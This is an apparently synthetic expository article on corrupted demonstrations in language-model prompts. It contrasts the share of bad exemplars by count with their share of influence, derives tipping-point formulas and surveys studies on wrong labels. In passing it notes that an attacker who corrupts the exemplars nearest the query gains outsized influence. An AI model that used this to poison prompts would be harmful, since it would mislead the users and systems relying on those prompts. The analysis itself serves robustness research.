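# Share of Corrupted Demonstrations versus Share of Influence in Language Model Prompts

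## Demonstrations, corruption and what is measured

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to take up a task from worked examples in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights. The user writes a few inputs with their answers, then a final input without one, and the model continues the text. The practice spread after OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers have since used it to test models and to perform tasks with them. Some examples in a prompt may have wrong answers or be off the subject, and an attacker may have planted some. Studies of the problem usually report the percentage of bad examples, so 8 bad examples among 32 count as 25%. But the 32 examples may not have equal effects, and those 8 may account for much more or much less than a quarter of the influence on the answer.

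### A prompt with two demonstrations

A short prompt for judging film reviews, adapted from Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, looks like this:

```
show us a good time -> positive
as dumb and cheesy -> negative
it's a charming and often affecting journey ->
```

The first two lines are demonstrations, also called exemplars. The last line is the query, and "positive" and "negative" are the label words. A language model computes a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. The experimenter takes the probabilities of the two label words and rescales them to sum to one. If "positive" has probability 0.62 and "negative" 0.08, the rescaled answer probability for "positive" is 0.62/0.70, or about 0.89.

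Without the two demonstrations, the model would still lean toward one answer. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) calls this the zero-shot prior, meaning the model's prediction from the task instructions alone. The prior can account for most of a model's accuracy. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 classified 96.4% of film-review sentences correctly with no demonstrations and 100.0% with 32 clean ones. Demonstrations could therefore raise accuracy on that task by at most 3.6 percentage points, but could lower it by much more.

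### Ways to corrupt a demonstration

"Corrupted" covers several different operations, and studies that report the same percentage may have done quite different things.

| Kind of corruption | Example |
|---|---|
| Random label | "show us a good time", with "positive" or "negative" chosen by coin toss |
| Flipped label | "show us a good time" → negative |
| Wrong rule | every "positive" in the prompt becomes "negative", and every "negative" becomes "positive" |
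| Changed input, correct label | "I can say … that this film is wonderful" → positive becomes "I can't say … that this film is wonderful" → negative |
| Irrelevant filler | "The sun rises in the east" → positive |

A label chosen at random from two options is correct half the time, so 16 randomly labelled demonstrations contain about 8 errors. With three options, they contain about 11. On average, random labelling leaves no information about the task in the pairing of inputs and labels. The prompt still contains the permitted answers, the kind of text to expect and the layout, and a model can use all of these.

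A flipped label is always wrong and is evidence for the opposite of the truth. One flipped label among many clean ones conflicts with the others. If the experimenter flips every label by the same scheme, the labels no longer conflict and the prompt consistently demonstrates a wrong rule. With two labels, the only such scheme is to swap them. For the three-label task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* changes "entailment" to "neutral", "neutral" to "contradiction" and "contradiction" to "entailment".

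A model that perfectly learns a wrong rule gets every answer wrong when scored against the true labels. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, therefore scored seven models of roughly a billion parameters against the swapped labels, and all seven scored higher with the demonstrations. How readily a model follows such a rule depends partly on its size.

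The last two kinds contain no misleading labels. "I can't say … that this film is wonderful" really is negative, but a prompt full of such sentences could still suggest that openings of this form signal a reversal, and a model might apply that pattern to a query that begins "I can say". Filler provides the layout and the label words but no information about sentiment. Qiu and colleagues used it as a control to measure the harm from disruption alone. When they replaced all 32 demonstrations, the prompt was 100% corrupted by count with either kind, but the same Llama 2 model fell from 100.0% to 85.6% with filler and to 56.9% with changed inputs.

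### Log-odds, and why accuracy can stand still

Accuracy is the share of queries on which the model prefers the right label. Log-odds keep track of how strongly it prefers it. If *p* is the answer probability of one label, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

A probability of 0.50 gives log-odds of 0 nats, 0.73 gives about 1, 0.88 about 2, 0.95 about 2.9 and 0.99 about 4.6. Negative values mean that the model prefers the other label. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, call this quantity the "margin" and define it as the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other one. They note that at a margin of 2 nats, the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other. The film review above, at 0.62 against 0.08, has a margin of 2.05.

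The log-odds scale suits questions about influence because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. A demonstration that doubles the odds adds 0.69 nats, whatever the model's starting probability. On the probability scale, the same change in log-odds has a large effect near 0.5 and a small one near 0 or 1. For example, one extra nat raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98.

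Accuracy changes only when the log-odds of the right label cross zero. Suppose corruption lowers the probability of the right label from 0.95 to 0.55. The log-odds fall from 2.94 to 0.20, a drop of more than nine tenths, but the answer still counts as correct. On another query, the probability falls from 0.52 to 0.48. The log-odds fall by only 0.16 nats, but the answer becomes an error. If a test set consists of queries the model answers confidently, accuracy can therefore stay the same even with a lot of corruption.

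Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found this pattern in practice. They gave four Falcon models film-review demonstrations with random labels. Accuracy fell appreciably only in the 40-billion-parameter base model. The average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability on the correct label) fell in all four, by 0.13 to 0.34. If those are natural logarithms, the typical probability on the correct label fell by about 12% to 29%.

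### The dispute over wrong labels

Much of the interest in corrupted demonstrations goes back to a surprising result in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). The study compared three prompts: one with no demonstrations, one with 16 correctly labelled demonstrations, and one with the same 16 demonstrations but labels drawn at random from the label set. It used 26 datasets (16 classification and 10 multiple choice) and six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. The study tested each model with two methods. The "direct" method computes the probability of each label given the input, and the "channel" method computes the probability of the input given each label. The paper counts these combinations as 12 models.

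Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Min and colleagues then varied the share of correct labels from 100% to zero. In three of the four combinations of model and task type that they discuss, demonstrations with only wrong labels gave 92% to 100% of the benefit of correct ones. The exception was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, which lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

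Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated news corpus lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and replacing the label words with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points for the direct models. Removing either the inputs or the labels left performance close to or below that of an empty prompt. They concluded that demonstrations mostly convey the kind of input, the possible answers and the format, while the link between input and label comes from pretraining.

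The results had weaknesses, some of which the researchers pointed out. The averages hid large differences between datasets. For example, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences. Several of the direct models were also hardly better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not make them much worse.

Yoo and colleagues (2022) replied within months in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. They again used 16 demonstrations and varied the share of correct labels, but they used the direct method, scored accuracy, and examined 17 classification datasets one at a time. Their main models were GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels and called its slope the sensitivity. Across the datasets, the slope was about 0.31, so each percentage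 point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points, and a fully mislabelled prompt lowered it by about 31.

Their second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, asks how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

GLER = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)

They clip the result to lie between 0 and 1. Their results on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, show how far two models can differ:

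| Demonstrations (SST-2) | GPT-J accuracy (%) | GPT-NeoX accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 74.5 |
| 16, all correct | 90.3 | 88.3 |
| 16, 75% correct | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| 16, 50% correct | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| 16, 25% correct | 61.7 | 70.9 |
| 16, all wrong | 49.4 | 70.7 |
| 16, random labels | 53.6 | 84.9 |

For GPT-NeoX the ratio is 3.3/13.7, or 0.24, which roughly matches what Min and colleagues described. For GPT-J it is about 2.5 before clipping, because the model scored 22 points lower with random labels than with no demonstrations.

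The steepest slope, 0.815, came from a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy fell from 80.5% with correct labels to 14.0% with wrong ones. Most of that drop seems to come from label frequencies. About nine in ten test items share one label, and wrong labels also change how often each label appears in the prompt. When Yoo and colleagues shuffled the correct labels among the demonstrations, which breaks the pairing of inputs and labels but keeps the frequencies, accuracy was 87.7%. They suspected that label frequencies played a role and reran the imbalanced datasets with balanced demonstrations. The slopes were still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J, so label frequencies don't fully explain the effect of wrong labels.

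The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Min and colleagues measured the 10-point loss for GPT-J with the channel method, and Yoo and colleagues also found lower sensitivity with that method. In Yoo and colleagues' results, most of the datasets with the flattest slopes were ones where the models could barely do the task.

Later work largely accepted both findings and split the ability in two. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguished task recognition, where demonstrations only identify a familiar task and random labels do little harm, from task learning, where the model learns the mapping from the pairs, so they must be correct. The original claim that correct labels hardly matter has not held up well as a general statement. In *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues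 (2023) measured a gap between all-correct and all-wrong labels of 8.5 points for GPT2-Large and 17.9 for GPT-J.

### What the count leaves out

Both sides of the dispute varied the number of wrong labels and recorded the total effect. Equal increases in that number did not have equal effects. On SST-2, GPT-J's accuracy fell 14 points with the first four wrong labels and 16 with the next four, rose 2 with the four after that, and fell 12 with the last four. The spread between runs is more informative. With 4 of 16 labels wrong, the standard deviation of accuracy over five random draws was 15.7 points, compared with 3.9 when all the labels were correct. Each draw used new demonstrations in both conditions, so the choice of sentences alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Which four labels were wrong, or where they appeared, seems to have mattered, although five draws is a small sample.

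Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found an even sharper step. Qwen3-8B saw eight demonstrations labelled "cat" or "dog" and then had to classify descriptions of dogs. It got 42% right when seven of the labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were. The eighth "cat" differs from the seventh because it also removes the last "dog" from the prompt.

The number of corrupted exemplars in a prompt does not measure how much each one influenced the model's answer. Qiu and colleagues have a name for the corrupted exemplars' share of the influence, but they did not measure it. If 4 of 16 labels are wrong and the log-odds of the right answer fall by one nat, those figures do not show how much of the model's answer depended on those 4 labels and how much on the other 12.

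## The nominal ratio and the effective share

The nominal ratio is the number of corrupted exemplars divided by the number of all exemplars. With *K* corrupted exemplars in a prompt of *M*, it is

*ρ* = *K* / *M*

The effective share uses weights in place of the count. Qiu and colleagues, who call it the "effective perturbed evidence mass", give each exemplar *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, the fraction of all exemplar influence on the prediction that belongs to that exemplar. No weight is negative, and the weights of all *M* exemplars sum to 1. The effective share is then

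*m* = sum of *w*ᵢ over the corrupted exemplars

Take a prompt with four exemplars whose weights, in order, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4:

| Corrupted exemplars | Nominal ratio *ρ* | Effective share *m* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% |
| 1 and 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 and 4 | 50% | 70% |

Qiu and colleagues write that *m* equals *ρ* only when all the weights are equal. That is slightly too strong, because corrupting exemplars 1 and 4 gives 50% on both measures. The two measures agree for every choice of corrupted exemplars if and only if the weights are equal. If every weight is 1/*M*, any *K* exemplars have a combined weight of *K*/*M*. Conversely, if *m* equals *ρ* whenever a single exemplar is corrupted, each weight must be 1/*M*.

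The weights describe influence on the prediction, not the attention scores a transformer computes internally. Qiu and colleagues allow them to depend on an exemplar's position, its wording, its similarity to the query, the difficulty of the task and the size of the model. Because the weights can change with the query, *m* depends on both the prompt and the query. Suppose another query reverses the four weights to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With exemplar 4 corrupted, the same prompt now has an effective share of 10% instead of 40%. A test set of a thousand queries therefore has one nominal ratio but up to a thousand effective shares, and the accuracy score averages over them.

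Some research supports treating influence as a set of weights. Kernel regression, a statistical method, predicts the answer for a new point by averaging the known answers, giving more weight to points more similar to the new one. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. According to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), Han and colleagues showed in 2025 that in-context learning approaches this kind of average as the number of examples grows, and they reconstructed language models' predictions from attention weights with high accuracy.

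Qiu and colleagues use the weights to describe the prompt as a mixture, in which clean exemplars supply 1 − *m* of the evidence and corrupted ones supply *m*. The model infers from this mixture what sort of inputs are likely and what rule connects them to the answers. A larger *m* moves that inference toward whatever the corrupted exemplars have in common. However, the same share can come from different evidence. In the four-exemplar prompt, a share of 40% can come from exemplar 4 alone or from exemplars 1 and 3, and the model may well answer differently in the two cases because the corrupted sentences are different.

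### Deleting one exemplar

Suppose someone deletes corrupted exemplar *i*, and the other exemplars keep their weights in proportion to one another. The remaining weights sum to 1 − *w*ᵢ, so dividing each by that amount makes them sum to 1 again. The corrupted exemplars that are left had a combined weight of *m* − *w*ᵢ, so the new effective share is

(*m* − *w*ᵢ) / (1 − *w*ᵢ)

Subtracting the old share gives

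change in *m* = −*w*ᵢ(1 − *m*) / (1 − *w*ᵢ)

With exemplars 3 and 4 corrupted, *m* is 0.7. Deleting exemplar 4 lowers *m* to 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, while deleting exemplar 3 lowers it to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The nominal ratio falls from 50% to 33% in both cases.

Deleting a clean exemplar raises the share from *m* to *m*/(1 − *w*ᵢ), an increase of *w*ᵢ*m*/(1 − *w*ᵢ). For example, deleting exemplar 2 raises the share from 0.7 to 0.875.

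Qiu and colleagues measure an exemplar's usefulness as the error rate without it minus the error rate with it, so a positive value means the exemplar helps. They approximate this by multiplying the change in *m* by the slope of the error rate against *m*. For example, suppose the error rate rises by half a percentage point for every point of *m*. Deleting exemplar 4 lowers *m* by 20 points and the error rate by 10, so its usefulness is −10 points. Deleting exemplar 2 raises *m* by 17.5 points and the error rate by 8.75, so its usefulness is +8.75 points.

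When a corrupted exemplar has some weight and the prompt also has influential clean ones, the sign of the corrupted exemplar's effect depends only on the slope. The exemplar does harm if errors rise with *m*. The formula doesn't depend on whether its label is correct, so even the correctly labelled "I can't say …" sentences are harmful if increasing their share leads to more errors on ordinary reviews.

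The slope can have the opposite sign on other queries. When Qiu and colleagues edited the test sentences in the same way as the exemplars, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model got 48.0% right with 32 clean exemplars and 88.7% with 32 edited ones. The edited exemplars helped only in comparison with clean ones, because the model got 93.6% right with no demonstrations. The smallest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models, with about 2 billion parameters each, did worse on the edited sentences as the proportion of edited exemplars rose, even though those exemplars matched the queries.

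The deletion formula gives every exemplar a usefulness of zero when the exemplars in a prompt are all clean or all corrupted, because *m* stays at 0 or 1 whichever one is deleted. But clean demonstrations can help, as they did for Llama 2 on ordinary reviews. The effective share describes only how the influence is divided, and deletion may also change the total amount of influence.

The approximation also uses the slope at a single point, so it is more reliable for small changes in *m* than for large ones. If 8 of 32 equally weighted exemplars are corrupted, deleting one corrupted exemplar lowers *m* by only about 0.024. In the four-exemplar prompt, *m* drops from 0.7 to 0.5, which is large enough that the slope could change.

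### What random placement does to the share

In their main experiments, Qiu and colleagues randomly chose which exemplars to corrupt. The implication for *m* follows from their definitions and a standard result about random samples, though they do not derive it.

If the weights stay the same whichever exemplars are corrupted, the average of *m* over random placements is exactly *ρ*, however unequal the weights are. Each exemplar has a *K*/*M* chance of being corrupted, so on average it adds *w*ᵢ × *K*/*M* to the effective share. Since the weights sum to 1, these contributions sum to *K*/*M*, which is *ρ*.

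Unequal weights do make *m* vary from one placement to the next. For a random choice of *K* exemplars,

variance of *m* = *K*(1 − *K*/*M*)*S*²

where *S*² is the sample variance of the weights: the sum of their squared distances from 1/*M*, divided by *M* − 1. The formula holds because *m* is *K* times the average weight in a sample drawn without replacement. For a given set of weights, the spread is greatest when half of the exemplars are corrupted.

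The weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 can be used to check the formula. Two exemplars out of four can be chosen in six ways, which give effective shares of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. These average 0.5, the nominal ratio, and their variance is 0.10/6, or about 0.0167. The formula gives the same variance, because *S*² is 0.05/3 and *K*(1 − *K*/*M*) is 1. The standard deviation is about 0.13, so the effective share typically differs from the nominal ratio by around 13 percentage points.

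In longer prompts, *m* can also vary a good deal. In a hypothetical prompt with 32 exemplars, the last four have half of the influence and the other 28 share the rest equally. If 8 exemplars chosen at random are corrupted, *m* averages 25% with a standard deviation of about 9 points. In roughly 30% of draws, none of the last four is corrupted and *m* is 14%. If an attacker corrupts the last eight, *m* is 57%.

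A systematic gap between *m* and *ρ* therefore has two possible sources. One is placement that is not random with respect to the weights, as when corruption is concentrated near the query or in the exemplars most similar to it. The other is weights that react to the corruption itself. Suppose that exemplars are otherwise alike, but a corrupted one has *r* times the weight of a clean one. Then

*m* = *rK* / (*rK* + *M* − *K*)

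When 8 of 32 exemplars are corrupted, the nominal ratio is 25%. The effective share is 14% if the model gives each corrupted exemplar half the normal weight, and 40% if it gives each one double. Placing the corrupted exemplars at random does not remove this kind of gap, because corrupting an exemplar changes its weight.

Qiu and colleagues suspect that models discount some corrupted exemplars. When they made the edited sentences look less like the originals, accuracy fell less at low nominal ratios. They suggest that corruption is harder to discount when it closely copies the form of a clean exemplar. That is plausible, but we can't tell from accuracy whether an exemplar had less weight or had the same weight and less misleading content.

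Variation between runs is also weak evidence of unequal weights. With all 32 exemplars corrupted, the effective share *m* is 1 in every run, but the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had a standard deviation of 7.4 points over 100 runs. Something else must have caused that variation, such as the choice or order of sentences in the prompt.

The result about averages applies to *m*, not to accuracy. If accuracy falls slowly at first and then steeply as *m* rises, a few placements with a high *m* can lower average accuracy more than the many placements with a low *m* raise it.

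### Where the weighted average breaks down

Qiu and colleagues call their account "an explanatory abstraction rather than a complete mechanistic account". This is fair, because they assume the model can be described with non-negative weights that sum to 1, and some kinds of influence do not fit that assumption.

#### Exemplars that push the wrong way

An exemplar with a wrong label can make the right answer less likely even when its weight is positive, because a positive weight moves the prediction toward the exemplar's label. The assumption that weights are nonnegative fails when an exemplar moves the prediction away from its own label. For instance, "as dumb and cheesy" → negative might serve as a contrast to a warm review and raise the model's probability that the warm review is positive.

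Influence scores based on performance do not distinguish a wrong label from a correct label that the model uses badly. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (Nguyen and Wong, 2023) scores examples by their effect on validation performance. One of its methods fits a linear model that predicts performance from which examples are in the prompt. The coefficients can be positive or negative and need not sum to 1. In *TICDA* (2026), which concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, a demonstration has a negative score if removing it lowers the average loss, which could happen in either case.

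He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, give a clear example of truly negative weights. They trained small transformers with a single layer to predict a number from example pairs related by a linear rule. Attention in a transformer is divided among units called heads, each of which computes its own weighted average. A model with one head learned to predict a constant times a weighted average of the example answers, much as in kernel regression. With two or more heads, the model learned to subtract one weighted average from another:

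prediction = constant × (average favouring similar inputs − average favouring opposite inputs)

The weights in each average sum to 1, so their differences sum to zero. Suppose three exemplars have similarities to the query of 1, 0 and −1, measured by the inner product of the inputs. With the constants that He and colleagues report for their two-head model, the net weights are about +0.30, 0 and −0.30. The negative weight makes sense because, under a linear rule, an input opposite to the query should have the opposite answer. But an exemplar's share of the total weight is undefined, because the total is zero.

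The models with two or more heads also predicted more accurately than the model with one, so the negative weights were not a flaw in training. The models were tiny and trained on artificial data, and large language models may combine their heads differently. Still, the experiment shows that exemplars' net weights can be negative and sum to something other than 1, even when the attention weights within every head are non-negative and sum to 1.

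Different ways of converting signed influences into shares give different results. Suppose four exemplars have additive effects of +1.0, +0.8, +0.6 and −0.4 nats on the log-odds of the right answer, and the last exemplar is corrupted. Dividing its effect by the net total of 2.0 gives a share of −20%. Setting negative values to zero gives 0%. Using absolute values gives 0.4/2.8, or 14%. The last method is closest to the definition of *m*, which covers only the amount of influence; the exemplars' content determines its direction. Even with this method, a clean exemplar that pushes toward the wrong answer would add to the clean share.

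#### Exemplars that matter only together

*Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* (2022) describes a test in which some exemplars demonstrate only addition, others only multiplication, and the query needs both. In a hypothetical extreme version with two exemplars, each would have no effect alone, but together they would raise the log-odds of the right answer by 2 nats.

By symmetry, each exemplar should have a weight of 0.5. Deleting one makes the deletion formula give the other a weight of 1, although it now has no influence. Corrupting one so that it no longer demonstrates its operation gives an effective share of 50% but removes the whole benefit. The removal scores also add up to 4 nats, because deleting either exemplar removes 2 nats, although the pair contributed only 2 in total.

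*IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, measures this kind of dependence with a simple difference. Leaving out its averaging over different contexts, it is

interaction = result with both − result with A only − result with B only + result with neither

If effects simply add up, the interaction is zero. For the two exemplars above it is +2 nats.

#### Duplicates

Now suppose two exemplars are identical, and either one alone raises the log-odds by 2 nats, but adding the second has no further effect. The interaction is −2 nats. Deleting one copy changes nothing, so both copies have a weight of zero under removal scores, even though deleting both lowers the log-odds by 2 nats. The nominal ratio has the opposite problem, because it counts a copy even if the copy has no effect. If one of four exemplars is corrupted, adding a copy of it raises *ρ* from 25% to 40%.

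Close substitutes are likely in practice. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, which conflicts with the independence assumption behind a common additive method. Demonstrations selected for their similarity to one query could overlap too.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares how much a segment of context helps a model on its own with how much the model loses when that segment is removed. In one test with Llama 3 8B, keeping only the segment that a method called TokenShapley ranked highest recovered 46% of the accuracy gained from the full context, but removing that segment lost only 6% of the gain. The other segments could evidently supply much of the same information. Removing a segment may also barely affect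 the answer if the model already learned its content in training. Trinh and colleagues therefore warn that a low score can mean either that the segment is irrelevant or that the model already knew the information.

#### How much interactions matter

Some evidence suggests that ignoring interactions can cause substantial error. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where hiding "never" turns the model's judgement from positive to negative. Methods that score words one at a time give positive credit to both "never" and "fails" and miss the double negative. Across three datasets, scores that included interactions reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than single-input scores did. The follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), also reports a 20% improvement.

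Removal scores can also miss much of the credit that is earned jointly. In one case in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a reference calculation gave three cooperating roles 3, 11 and 0 points. Removing one role at a time gave them 0, 8 and 0, which left 6 of the 14 points unassigned.

*When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026) tested every combination of five pieces of context for personalised text and found three interactions distinguishable from zero. Two were positive, at 0.026 and 0.028 on its measure of appropriateness, and one was negative, at −0.040. In the negative interaction, an irrelevant piece of context reduced the contribution of a relevant one.

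These studies used words, sentences, facts and agents as inputs, so their figures do not carry over directly to demonstrations. A weighted average may be a good approximation for a prompt of 32 varied exemplars that each have a small effect. It is least reliable for short prompts, prompts with near-duplicate exemplars, and tasks in which different exemplars demonstrate different steps.

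## Influence share and strength of response

The effective share is the fraction of the demonstrations' influence that comes from the corrupted ones, and it doesn't measure how large the total influence is. Suppose that corrupted demonstrations hold half of the influence in each of two prompts. The corruption hardly matters in the first prompt if all its demonstrations together can move the log-odds by only 0.2 nats, but it may decide the answer in the second if they can move them by 6 nats. Predicting the answer therefore also requires the prior, *b*, which is the model's log-odds for the right answer before any demonstrations, and the total context evidence, Λ (capital lambda), which is how far all the demonstrations together can move those log-odds.

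### A formula for flipped labels

In a task with two labels, where corruption means flipping a label, each demonstration is evidence for either the ordinary rule or the reversed one. Labelling "as dumb and cheesy" as "negative" supports the ordinary rule, so it also makes "positive" more likely for a warm review. Labelling the same phrase as "positive" supports the reversed rule and makes "positive" less likely for the warm review.

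If exemplar *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, let it add Λ*w*ᵢ nats when it is clean and subtract Λ*w*ᵢ when its label is flipped. The clean exemplars add Λ(1 − *m*) in total and the flipped ones subtract Λ*m*, so

log-odds = *b* + Λ(1 − *m*) − Λ*m* = *b* + Λ(1 − 2*m*)

This simple model assumes that evidence adds up and that flipping a label reverses an exemplar's effect without changing its size. Each percentage point of *m* lowers the log-odds by 0.02Λ. The answer changes when the log-odds reach zero, and solving for *m* gives the tipping share:

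tipping share = (Λ + *b*) / (2Λ)

| Prior *b* | Total evidence Λ | Log-odds, all clean | Log-odds, all flipped | Tipping share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 75% |
| −2 | 4 | 2 | −6 | 25% |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 | never reached |

Without a prior, the side with most of the influence wins. A prior in favour of the right answer raises the tipping share. Once *b* exceeds Λ, the right answer stays ahead even if every label in the prompt is flipped. This may be why the small models in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* could not flip their labels.

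The factor 1 − 2*m* also follows from a model of belief that Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues proposed in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They assume that a rule loses log-likelihood in proportion to the number of labels that contradict it. If *K* of *M* labels are flipped, *K* labels contradict the ordinary rule and *M* − *K* contradict the reversed one. The difference is *M* − 2*K*, or *M*(1 − 2*ρ*), and *m* replaces *ρ* when the weights are unequal. However, all the labels in each of their prompts followed the same rule, so they did not test the factor on mixed prompts. In one test, they permuted the three sentiment labels of financial news sentences. Their fitted belief model predicted the probability of the permuted label with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data, although those data also included runs in which they altered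 the language model's internal activations.

Gao and Gao provide rough values for *b* and Λ. They gave three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters prompts with 12 demonstrations, once with natural label words such as "animal" and "food" and once with the two words swapped. In the formula, the log-odds of the natural answer are *b* + Λ with the natural labels and *b* − Λ with the swapped ones, so the two results determine both quantities. Λ, the part that followed the demonstrations, was 2.7 to 2.9 nats, and *b*, the part that followed the meaning of the words, was 2.2 to 2.7 nats.

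Those figures imply tipping shares of roughly 90% to 100%. With equal weights, 10 of the 12 labels could be wrong and the average log-odds would still favour the natural answer. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment covered only the two extremes and the formula assumes a linear change between them. The word-meaning part is only a stand-in for *b*, since the demonstrations were in the prompt when Gao and Gao measured it.

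### Corruption that leaves the labels correct

The formula does not fit the edited sentences of Qiu and colleagues, such as "I can't say … that this film is wonderful", which is labeled negative. That label is correct under the ordinary rule. If only labels that contradict the rule count as flipped, a prompt full of such sentences is clean, and the formula predicts no harm. If the edited exemplars count as flipped, the formula implies that they teach the reversed rule, which they don't.

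One way to extend the formula is to add a number *s* for the support that a corrupted exemplar gives the right answer, compared with a clean exemplar of the same weight:

log-odds = *b* + Λ(1 − *m* + *sm*)

A flipped label has *s* = −1, which gives the original formula. An exemplar irrelevant to the answer has *s* = 0, and a harmless edit has *s* = 1. With *s* = 0, the log-odds never fall below a positive prior, however large *m* is. For edited sentences, *s* probably depends on the query, which makes it another unknown alongside *b*, Λ and the weights.

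### Adding more exemplars

Λ may also depend on the length of the prompt. As the number of exemplars grows, Λ stays fixed if the model averages them but grows if the model accumulates evidence from them. The table shows how the tipping share changes in each case when *b* is 2 and Λ is 2 at eight exemplars.

| Exemplars | Λ stays fixed | Λ grows with the square root of the number | Λ grows in proportion to the number |
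|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| 128 | 100% | 63% | 53% |

If evidence adds up across demonstrations, it outweighs the model's prior in a long prompt, and the share of flipped labels needed to reverse the answer falls toward 50%. The same percentage of flipped labels can then reverse the answer in a long prompt but not in a short one.

The two accounts also differ on whether clean exemplars can dilute flipped ones. If evidence grows in proportion to the number of exemplars and the weights are equal, only the surplus of clean over flipped exemplars matters. A prompt with 20 clean and 12 flipped exemplars then has the same effect as one with 8 clean exemplars and no flipped ones. If the evidence is averaged instead, the mixed prompt has only a quarter of the effect of the clean one.

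*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) calculates the effect of accumulation alone. An ideal Bayesian predictor received demonstrations that each favoured the intended task over two competitors by a controlled average amount. In one setting, the probability left on the competitors fell from 0.503 after one demonstration to about one in a hundred million after 64.

Language models seem to accumulate evidence more slowly than that. For a prompt with *N* demonstrations that all agree, Bigelow and colleagues use

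log-odds = *b* + *γN*^(1 − *α*)

where *γ* sets the strength of the evidence and *α* sets how quickly extra exemplars lose value. The log-odds here refer to the demonstrated rule, which the model may at first think unlikely. If *α* is 0.5, four times as many exemplars give twice the evidence. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which studies how models infer the structure of a graph from context, uses the same combination of a prior and slowing accumulation. Both papers solve for the number of examples at which the log-odds reach zero. With *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, a prior of −4 nats takes 16 examples to overcome, and a prior of −8 takes 64.

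Measurements inside models suggest that the growth may level off altogether. Gao and Gao found that the parts of a model that look up labels give a nearly fixed total of attention to the exemplars that match the query, however many there are. One such part of Qwen3-4B put 18% of its attention on six matching labels and 19% on nine. Attention need not equal influence, but averaging would produce a fixed total.

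*From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a model's internal representation of the task. With more demonstrations, the average representation moved away from its starting point and toward a limit. Its distance from that limit shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, so going from 8 to 16 would roughly halve it. Λ most likely grows with the number of demonstrations, but more and more slowly. A result for 25% corruption in a prompt of 8 demonstrations may therefore not carry over to a prompt of 32, even if the effective share is the same.

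### The film-review experiment

Qiu and colleagues avoided this complication in their main experiment by using 32 exemplars throughout. The sentences came from AdvGLUE, a set of texts for testing robustness. The researchers replaced 0, 8, 16, 24 or 32 of the exemplars with versions edited to have the opposite sentiment, and updated the labels to match. Every exemplar and the query came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis, so the model was unlikely to do a different task. The model could answer only with one of the two label words. Accuracy for each condition was averaged over 100 random seeds. The scores without demonstrations are consistent with a test set of 110 sentences, which would make each answer worth about 0.9 percentage points.

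They tested 15 models in three ways: with edited exemplars and original queries, with irrelevant filler and original queries, and with edited exemplars and edited queries. These are some of the accuracies (in %) on the original queries:

| Model and replacement | 0% replaced | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, edited | 100.0 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, filler | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 85.6 |
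| Llama 3.1 70B, edited | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, filler | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
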